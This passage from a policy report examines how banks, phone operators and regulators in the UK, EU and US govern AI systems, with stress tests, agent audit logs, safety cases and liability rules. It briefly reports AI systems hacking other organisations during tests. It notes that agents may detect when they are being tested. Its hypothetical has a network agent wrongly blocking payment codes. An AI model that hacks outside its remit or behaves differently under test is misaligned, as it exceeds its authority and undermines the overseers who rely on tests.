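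Progress became more concrete in the autumn. On 30 September Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, wrote that regulation "is not, in my view, the right place to start" (The Straits Times, *AI valuations could see 'sharper correction', Bank of England warns*). He wanted understanding, testing and credible points of intervention first. The FPC said the same day that the summer's incidents, in which AI systems had hacked other organisations during tests, reinforced its call for firms to prepare (LBC, *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*). By 21 October the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026).

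In November the Bank confirmed that its 2027 operational resilience test will include threats from frontier AI. It is also preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate during several cyber incidents at once, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

This meets roughly half of the committee's request, because the 2027 test covers cyber incidents and the disruption they cause but not the market shocks the committee also asked about. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the FPC examined in November how markets might behave when many AI agents respond to similar information, but that work did not test firms against the risk. Neither the Bank nor the FCA appears to have set a date for a market test.

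A good market test would use the agents themselves. The Bank could give participating firms the same day of news, including one false report, and have each firm run its agents with their real instructions on simulated accounts. It would then add up the orders, calculate the new prices and send them back for another round. The firms would not need to reveal their instructions to one another. An agent might detect that it is being tested, and the results would be out of date after the next model updates. Even so, the Bank would learn how similarly the agents react, which surveys of AI adoption do not measure.

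### Proving what a telecoms agent did

Phone companies are working on a narrower kind of evidence. Pearce asks how much freedom an operator can safely give an AI agent if the operator cannot prove what the agent did, why, or whether it stayed within its limits.

TM Forum, the industry association that grades autonomous networks, has supported several projects on this. One of them checks identity, policy, observability and evidence. Only approved agents can connect, software compares each action with the operator's rules before it takes effect, staff can watch the agents at work, and the system keeps evidence of important decisions. The project team demonstrated it in June 2026, according to TM Forum's *If you cannot trust the agent, you cannot scale autonomy*.

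A second project deals with agents from different suppliers. Operators register approved procedures in advance, and the agents follow these instead of inventing their own. A log that nobody can alter records each exchange between suppliers' agents, so an investigator can replay it. The team estimates that such agents could cut the time to fix faults by up to 80% (TM Forum's *Autonomy fails without trust*), but this figure is not a measurement from a live network.

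In October 2026 TM Forum and the consultancy Accenture added a certification for how well operators govern AI, according to TelecomTV's *What's up with… TM Forum, Etisalat, telco capex*. TM Forum's existing autonomy certificates grade how much a network does by itself. By its count, the number at Level 4 rose from 15 at six operators to 53 at 20, as reported in TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026). An operator can reach Level 4 without showing that its customers lose service less often. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the operators' alliance NGMN, still calls for work to close gaps in the mechanisms for trusting agents.

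Records like these would have been very useful after several of the outages described earlier, and they make it much harder for an impostor agent to go unnoticed. But like a signed payment instruction, they cannot show that a permitted action was a good one. In the earlier example of two neighbouring cells, customers would repeatedly lose their connection even though the log was complete and every entry passed the policy check.

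### Measuring harm to customers

The CBEST figures above do not show how many honest customers the banks turned away, so claims about harmlessness need measurements of their own.

For card payments, the obvious measure is the share of honest payments that the bank blocks. This is hard to calculate because the bank can't observe whether a blocked payment would have proved honest or fraudulent. Banks can ask customers, but not all of them answer. A bank can also let a small random sample of suspicious payments through and wait for complaints. In the first section's example, about 92% of the blocked payments were honest. If that bank let through a random 400 of the payments it would otherwise block, about 33 would prove fraudulent, and the bank could estimate the honest share of such payments to within about three percentage points. It would have to reimburse the victims, so it would probably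 limit the sample to small payments, which would make the result less reliable for large ones.

An average can also hide harm that falls mostly on one group of customers. If a bank blocks 0.1% of honest payments overall, the rate could be 0.04% for most customers and 3% for the one in 50 who recently moved to the country. Another useful measure is the number of people who could not pay by any means for more than an hour.

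For phone networks, the most important measure is the number of emergency calls that fail. The emergency service has no record of a call that never reached it, and the operator may have no record of a phone that could not connect, so both need to compare their records and place test calls. If 3,000 test calls succeed in one afternoon, the 3/n rule does not justify concluding that fewer than one call in 1,000 fails. An outage would have stopped all 3,000, so they count as little more than one observation. Test calls spread over many days, places and phones give much stronger evidence.

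### A safety case for the railway ticket

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The nuclear and rail industries also use them.

The report began with a customer buying a railway ticket in a phone app. The main claim of a safety case for that payment might be that the service can authorise such payments for the next three months without unacceptable harm to customers or other firms. That claim would rest on smaller ones, such as those below. "None apparent" means no public evidence seems to exist, although companies may have private records.

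| Claim | Type | What could support it | Public evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider cannot alter the fraud model or forge the bank's answer | Security | Attack tests on the bank and card network | Partial, from tests of single firms |
| A break-in at one supplier does not expose many banks | Security | Attack tests on shared suppliers | None apparent |
| The bank blocks at most one honest payment in 1,000, in every large group of customers | Harmlessness | Random samples of suspicious payments | None apparent |
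| An update to the card network's model does not make the bank refuse far more payments | Harmlessness | A joint test of both models on past payments | None apparent |
| If the AI fails, simple rules take over within seconds | Harmlessness | Regular drills at full load | Card networks do this for ordinary outages, none apparent for faulty AI |
| If the phone network fails, the customer can still pay or travel | Harmlessness | Outage records and joint exercises | Mixed, and the Rogers outage counts against it |
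| A fault at one supplier stops only a few banks | Harmlessness | Supplier records and joint exercises | The CrowdStrike outage counts against it |
| Accidents stop payments nationwide less than once a century | Harmlessness | Measured failure rates for each safeguard | None apparent |

Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. Before installing a new model, a card network could run a million past payments through it and give the banks the new scores. Each bank would then run its own model on those scores and count how many more payments it would refuse. This would require a few days' delay and an agreement to share data, but no new science. The last claim is much harder to support, for the reasons given above.

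Writing the claims down separately also shows how quickly confidence falls as claims are added. If the main claim depends on all eight being true, and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is about 66%.

A safety case can also make people wrongly confident that a system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. A bank could easily make the same mistake about a fraud model that has run without trouble for three years.

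To guard against this, someone who gains nothing from a favourable answer should try to disprove each claim, and the case should list in advance the events that would invalidate it. For the ticket payment, these could be any update to either fraud model that has not been through the joint test, or a single hour in which the bank blocks more than twice its usual share of honest payments.

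## Who is responsible for the connected whole?

Someone must be responsible for each claim in a safety case, but the law usually assigns responsibility for a single part of the connected system. Banks are responsible for their payments and phone companies for their networks, and a few large suppliers now answer directly to financial supervisors. But no company or regulator in the EU, the UK or the US appears to have a duty to examine how a particular bank's AI and a phone operator's AI affect each other. Most of the rules below apply to ordinary software as well as AI, and the fines described here all followed failures of ordinary software or of the people running it.

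### Companies that build and adapt models

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model and give information to companies that build on it. Developers of the most powerful models must also look for risks that could spread across the EU, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

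These duties require developers to say little about any particular use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer does not have to explain how its model's risks differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London, and probably could not.

Neither the UK nor the US federal government has a comparable law for model developers. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

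Financial rules mostly reach developers through their customers' contracts. The July 2026 statement on frontier models from the EU's financial supervisors put no new legal duties on suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*. But DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance, obliges banks to sign technology contracts that require suppliers to report incidents, plan for disasters, allow audits, return the bank's data and accept rules on subcontractors. If the service supports a critical function, the supplier must also take part in attack tests. A small bank may find it hard to get a very large developer to accept these terms.

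An integrator often adapts the developer's model to a task and connects it to the bank's systems. Under the AI Act, an integrator that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system, or substantially changes the system, takes over the original provider's duties. Otherwise, its duties come mainly from its contract, and the usual remedy for a breach is a claim for damages.

### Suppliers that supervisors call critical

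Under DORA, the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities can place a technology supplier under direct oversight. They named the first 19 on 18 November 2025. *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party service providers* (2025), a notice from Spain's securities regulator, CNMV, describes how they chose them. The authorities started with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They then assessed each supplier's systemic importance, its role in firms' critical functions and how easily customers could replace it. Suppliers could respond before the authorities decided.

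Dudkowiak's *ESAs Publish First List of Critical ICT Providers Under DORA* lists the critical providers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, integrators such as Accenture and Capgemini, and three telecoms companies (Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange). DORA oversight of the telecoms companies covers the services they sell to financial firms, not how they run mobile networks for everybody else.

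The authorities can demand information, inspect a supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses to provide information, blocks an inspection or does not report what it has done about a recommendation, they can impose a daily penalty. The law, as reproduced by Springlex (2022), caps the penalty at 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for no more than six months. A company with an annual turnover of €365 billion would pay up to €10 million a day, or about €1.8 billion over six months, which is about 0.5% of its annual turnover.

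The supplier faces no fine if it reports back but declines to make the change. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. But forcing hundreds of banks to leave a cloud company at short notice might cause the disruption the order was meant to prevent, so the supplier may not take the threat seriously.

Geography further weakens the authorities' position. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that the list includes some EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. For example, the authorities can question Amazon's Luxembourg subsidiary, but its US parent makes many of the decisions about how the cloud works.

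The UK has a similar scheme for what it calls critical third parties, with rules in force since January 2025. HM Treasury chooses the suppliers, using criteria Parliament set in 2023. Three authorities then oversee them jointly: the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. In July 2026 the Treasury named the first four, the cloud companies Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). All four cloud companies and Bloomberg also have a company on the EU list.

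UK regulators oversee only those supplier services that matter to the whole financial system. A supplier must identify and manage risks to those services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). The regulators can also make rules for individual suppliers, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. They can publicly censure a supplier that breaks the rules, or restrict or ban its services to financial firms, but they cannot fine it. They have not yet decided who pays for the oversight. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that a consultation on this runs until 19 January 2027.

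Neither list includes a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft sell AI models but are listed for their cloud services. The EU list could soon include specialist developers. According to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*, Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, said on 2 December 2026 that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no date. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI company on the list "sooner rather than later".

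In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury designate the AI and cloud providers it considered critical. After the July announcement, the committee said the government might need to designate specific AI firms as their use grew, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

The US has no such list, but the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets bank supervisors examine work that an outside company does for a bank as if the bank did it itself. In practice the bank usually bears the penalty. In 2019 an intruder took the data of about 100 million people from servers that the US bank Capital One rented from Amazon. The supervisor of national banks fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud.

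### Banks and exchanges

A bank that buys an AI system remains legally responsible for what the system does, even though the bank did not build it and may know little about how the supplier trained it. Freas, Werry and Simon write in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* that the Financial Stability Board's draft guidance called this an "accountability gap".

DORA makes a bank's board responsible for its technology risks. The bank must keep a register of its suppliers, test its systems and report major incidents. In 2025, the first year of reporting, EU financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. About 29% began with an outside supplier, while about 10% were cyberattacks or other security incidents. Because each affected firm sends its own report, one supplier's outage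 can appear many times in these figures. DORA leaves penalties to the member states, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) found that the maximum fines differ considerably.

The AI Act adds duties for AI that scores the creditworthiness of individuals, which it treats as high-risk. Loans to companies fall outside this rule, and the Act explicitly exempts fraud detection. Reed and colleagues list five duties for firms that use a high-risk system:

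- follow the developer's instructions;
- have competent people oversee the system;
- make sure the input data is good enough;
- monitor the system and keep its logs;
- suspend it if risks emerge.

A firm that fails to do this could face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Banks were due to comply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed the date for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. (The later date of 2 August 2028 is for AI built into products such as machinery.)

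UK law also makes individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank has to assign each important area to a named executive. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban the executive for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its accounts to a new computer system, which failed, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble reaching their money. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and it paid customers £32.7 million in redress. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure that TSB managed its main technology supplier properly.

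Reasonable steps will be harder to define for an AI agent. In theory, FCA rules require firms to achieve certain outcomes, whatever the reason for a failure, but Reed and colleagues argue that the duty is weaker in practice. Regulators mostly ask firms to run good risk controls, and no control prevents every failure, so a firm that can show careful controls will probably escape a heavy penalty for an isolated mistake. A 2026 review for the FCA accepted that AI agents could make it difficult to find any responsible person.

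US rules for trading are more specific. Under the market access rule, a broker that gives customers access to an exchange must have automatic checks that block mistaken orders and orders above preset limits, and it must keep those checks under its direct and exclusive control. Knight Capital paid $12 million in 2013 in the first case under this rule. The rule would also apply to orders from a customer's AI agent, but each broker checks only the orders that pass through its own systems, so a thousand agents selling at once could all stay below their brokers' limits.

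Regulation SCI covers exchanges, clearing houses and some large trading platforms. They must make sure that their systems, including those another company runs for them, have enough capacity and can recover from failures. They must also report serious problems quickly to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, paid $10 million in 2024 because its exchanges and other subsidiaries told the SEC about an intrusion too late.

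### What US supervisors asked about agents

US supervisors issued guidance on the risks of banks' models in 2000 and expanded it in 2011. They ask banks to understand a model's limits, monitor its results and have someone independent check it. Guidance is not a rule, so supervisors cannot fine a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act against unsafe practices.

In October 2026 three US supervisors were asking banks of all sizes about AI agents, according to the Reuters report in the Khaleej Times. They were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. They wanted to know:

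- what limits banks put on their agents, and what stops an agent from exceeding its authority;
- who monitors and approves an agent's actions;
- whether the bank can trace and audit an agent's decisions;
- whether people still take part in important decisions;
- how the bank can shut an agent down;
- whether it uses agents in cyber defence, for example to rank threats and respond to them;
- whether it uses technology developed in China.

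Reuters' sources said the supervisors were still collecting information and had not told banks what to do. The supervisors declined to comment. The reported questions resemble the single-firm safeguards described earlier, and none covers what a bank's agent would do if agents at other banks or a phone company reacted to the same event.

### Phone operators

The EU's main cybersecurity law outside finance is the NIS2 directive. It covers accidents as well as attacks, and requires phone operators, cloud companies and many others to manage risks to their networks, including risks from suppliers. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident. Member states must set the maximum fine for large operators to at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

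The AI Act also treats some AI in critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, with the same postponed date of 2 December 2027. This covers only "safety components", meaning parts that protect the infrastructure or people's safety. An AI program that tilts antennas for better speed probably does not qualify, although a bad decision by it could leave people without service.

The UK's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 counts anything that harms a network's availability or performance as a "security compromise", so operators have to prepare for faulty updates as well as hackers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine an operator up to 10% of its relevant turnover. Ofcom also enforces separate rules that protect emergency calls, and fined BT £17.5 million in 2024 after nearly 14,000 attempts to call the emergency services failed in one day.

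In the US, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires operators to report large outages and sets reliability rules for emergency calls. T-Mobile paid $19.5 million to settle an FCC investigation into a 12-hour outage in 2020 that stopped more than 20,000 emergency calls. The US has no general network security duty like the British one. The FCC tried to create one in January 2025 by reinterpreting a wiretapping law, but withdrew that decision in November.

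### Supervisors, central banks and governments

Sector supervisors have powers over firms but owe only limited duties to the people those firms harm. In the UK, a customer generally cannot sue the FCA or the PRA for poor supervision unless the regulator acted in bad faith. Parliament can question and embarrass them, which is probably the main sanction they face.

Central banks are responsible for the stability of the whole financial system, so they come closest to having a duty to look at connections. But their powers mostly don't extend beyond finance. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can direct the PRA and FCA to act in some areas. It can also make recommendations to others, but a phone company does not have to follow them. The European Systemic Risk Board can only issue warnings and recommendations.

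Governments have the broadest responsibility. A 2022 EU directive on critical infrastructure requires each member state to assess, at least every four years, how much sectors such as banking and digital infrastructure depend on one another. The first assessments were due in January 2026. These assessments cover broad dependence between sectors, so a government could conclude that banks need phone networks without learning how two particular AI programs would affect each other.

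The US once had a document meant to cover the entire chain. In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a framework on roles and responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure, with recommendations for cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. For example, the department recommended that developers test models for dangerous abilities and that operators keep people involved in important decisions. It wrote the framework with a board that included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. No one was legally required to follow it.

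The document lost its official backing after 67 days. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had led to the board, and the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. The document is now mainly of historical interest. It recommended that the groups share information, but even while it had official backing, no one had the power to make a bank and a phone company test their systems together.

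### One bad Friday

A hypothetical failure in the UK shows how these duties work in combination. A specialist company supplies the same fraud model to three banks, which run it on a designated cloud. At 8 a.m. on a Friday, an update makes the model refuse 5% of honest card payments. By noon the banks have refused 500,000 of 10 million honest payments. If each refusal affects a different customer, and a quarter of those customers dial their bank four times because the lines are busy, the banks receive 500,000 calls.

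A phone operator has given an AI agent permission to limit traffic that looks like an attack. The agent mistakes the surge for an attack and restricts calls and texts to and from the three banks, though emergency calls still get through. Those texts carry the one-time codes that customers need to confirm suspicious payments. Without the codes, more payments fail and more customers call, so the agent keeps the restrictions in place.

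| Who | Main duty | Did they meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Do what its contracts with the banks require | Yes, if it gave the agreed notice of the update |
| Cloud company | Keep its important services running | Yes |
| Integrator | Connect the model as agreed | Yes |
| The three banks | Keep disruption within the limits they have set, and manage suppliers | Probably not, if nobody tested the update |
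| The banks' senior managers | Take reasonable steps to prevent a breach | Depends on what they did and recorded |
| Phone operator | Prepare for risks to its service, and protect emergency calls | Probably, if it had tested the agent with sudden surges |
| FCA, PRA and Bank of England | Supervise the banks and the cloud company | Yes |
| Ofcom | Supervise the phone operator | Yes |

The banks are the most exposed. UK rules require them to set in advance the maximum tolerable disruption to each important service, and to stay within that limit even in severe but plausible conditions. They also have to identify what each service relies on, so they should have considered what would happen if text messages failed. The operator should have considered sudden surges in calls.

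But nobody was required to find out that refused payments would cause a surge, which would lead the agent to stop the codes and so cause more refused payments. The banks had no right to see the agent's rules. The FCA could not order the operator to reveal them, and Ofcom could not inspect the fraud model. HM Treasury could have designated the phone operator as a critical third party, but none of the nine suppliers designated so far is a phone operator.

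### Who would pay?

Customers would suffer first, through missed trains, late fees and unpaid bills. A UK bank may not refuse an authorised payment that meets all the conditions in the customer's contract, but contracts normally let it refuse payments it suspects are fraudulent. The law then treats the payment instruction as never received, so the usual compensation for late payments does not apply. A customer could complain that the bank had treated them unfairly, and the Financial Ombudsman Service could order the bank to pay for losses and inconvenience.

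Shops would probably bear most of the cost of their lost sales. English courts rarely award damages for a purely financial loss caused by carelessness when the two sides have no contract. A shop could try to sue the phone operator under the Telecommunications (Security) Act, but it would need Ofcom's consent, and the operator could defend itself by showing it had taken all reasonable steps.

The banks would then try to recover money from the model's developer. Software contracts often limit such claims to about a year's fees. A bank that lost £30 million and paid £2 million a year for the model might recover only £2 million. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a failed machine generally depends on whether someone could foresee the failure and took precautions. The developer could argue that it could not have foreseen the phone operator's part in this failure.

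In the EU, the banks would report the incident under DORA and the operator would report it under NIS2, to different authorities. Those authorities can exchange reports, so someone might notice the connection afterwards. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would not apply to the fraud model, even after December 2027. New EU rules make developers liable for defective software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, even if they were not careless. These liability rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but they do not cover a declined card.

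US customers with debit cards might do better. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act makes a bank liable for losses caused by its failure to make a payment that the customer properly ordered. Here too there are exceptions, and much depends on the terms of the account.

### The case for holding the deploying firm responsible

European data protection authorities come closest to holding that whoever uses an AI system is responsible for everything it does. The Dutch tax authority used an automated system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but according to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch data protection authority rejected this because choosing to use the system made the tax authority responsible for its results. UK financial regulators take a similar position on suppliers, and the FCA has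 suggested that it would be unlikely to accept an AI's autonomy as a defence.

Holding the bank responsible makes it clear whom a customer should complain to, and the bank cannot shift the blame to a chain of suppliers. The bank also chose the system, knows how the system is used and can switch it off. If it had to pay for every failure, it would have a good reason to demand better terms or buy a safer system.

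Reed and colleagues reply that this assumes knowledge the bank may not have. Developers know how their models tend to fail but keep some of this confidential, and other risks appear only when several companies' products work together. They also warn that firms have an incentive to monitor their AI loosely, because close monitoring produces evidence against them and loose monitoring lets them claim ignorance. Regulators could reduce that incentive by punishing poor monitoring, but they cannot give a bank control over another company's phone network.

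Losses can also fall on firms that are not best placed to prevent them. Suppose a better test of a shared model would cost £1 million a year and save each of 100 banks £100,000. The test would save ten times its cost, but no bank would pay for it alone. The developer could run it once for all of them, but has less reason to if the banks bear the losses.

### The case for direct duties on suppliers

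Reed and colleagues want the law to divide responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew and could have prevented. The bank would keep the main responsibility. Microsoft funded the research, although more duties on suppliers would not obviously serve its interests. The Treasury Committee also favours direct oversight of critical suppliers, and the EU officials quoted by CNA expect that oversight to extend to AI companies. Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Bank of France, suggested that regulators might eventually set deadlines for installing security patches.

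A supervisor that can question a supplier directly does not have to rely on a hundred banks with little bargaining power. It can also learn how many of those banks would fail together, which no single bank can see. If the developer had been designated, it might have had to show that it introduced updates gradually, and it might have stopped the bad Friday's update after a few hundred mistakes.

One objection is that a developer does not know how each customer will use its model, so it cannot reasonably answer for every result. Shared responsibility could also let everyone blame someone else. The UK regulators try to prevent this by insisting that their scheme does not replace the banks' own duties, but a bank may still check less carefully once it knows that three authorities are watching its supplier. A foreign government can also overrule any promise a supplier makes to European supervisors,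 as customers learned in June when a US directive led to the sudden loss of two models.

Designating the developer might have prevented the bad update, but it would still have left half of the Friday failure unexamined. A real wave of fraud or an ordinary bank outage could also have set off a surge of calls, and the phone operator's agent would have reacted in the same way.

### The case for one authority across sectors

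A House of Lords committee proposed something close to this in 2021, when it called for an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. The committee was considering extreme risks in general, not AI, but its argument applies well here. An authority with powers over both banks and phone companies could have asked what the agent would do if three banks' call centres were overwhelmed, and could have ordered a joint test, which no sector supervisor could do alone.

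Critics can fairly say that a new body would know less about payments than the FCA and less about networks than Ofcom, and that it could not examine every connection. Sector supervisors might pay less attention to connections once another authority was responsible for them, and then nobody else would notice one that the authority overlooked. The short life of the US framework also suggests that a new body might not last, although one created by law would be harder to abolish than an advisory board.

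A joint duty for existing regulators would avoid some of these problems. The FCA and Ofcom already work with the competition and data protection regulators in the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum has no legal powers of its own, but Parliament could require its members to choose a few important connections each year and give them the power to make firms test these together. They could start with services that clearly depend on each other, such as bank payments and text messages. For the failure described above, the banks would replay a faulty update on past payments, estimate the resulting calls and send the figures to the phone operator. The operator would then run its agent on a copy of its network and check whether the codes still arrived.
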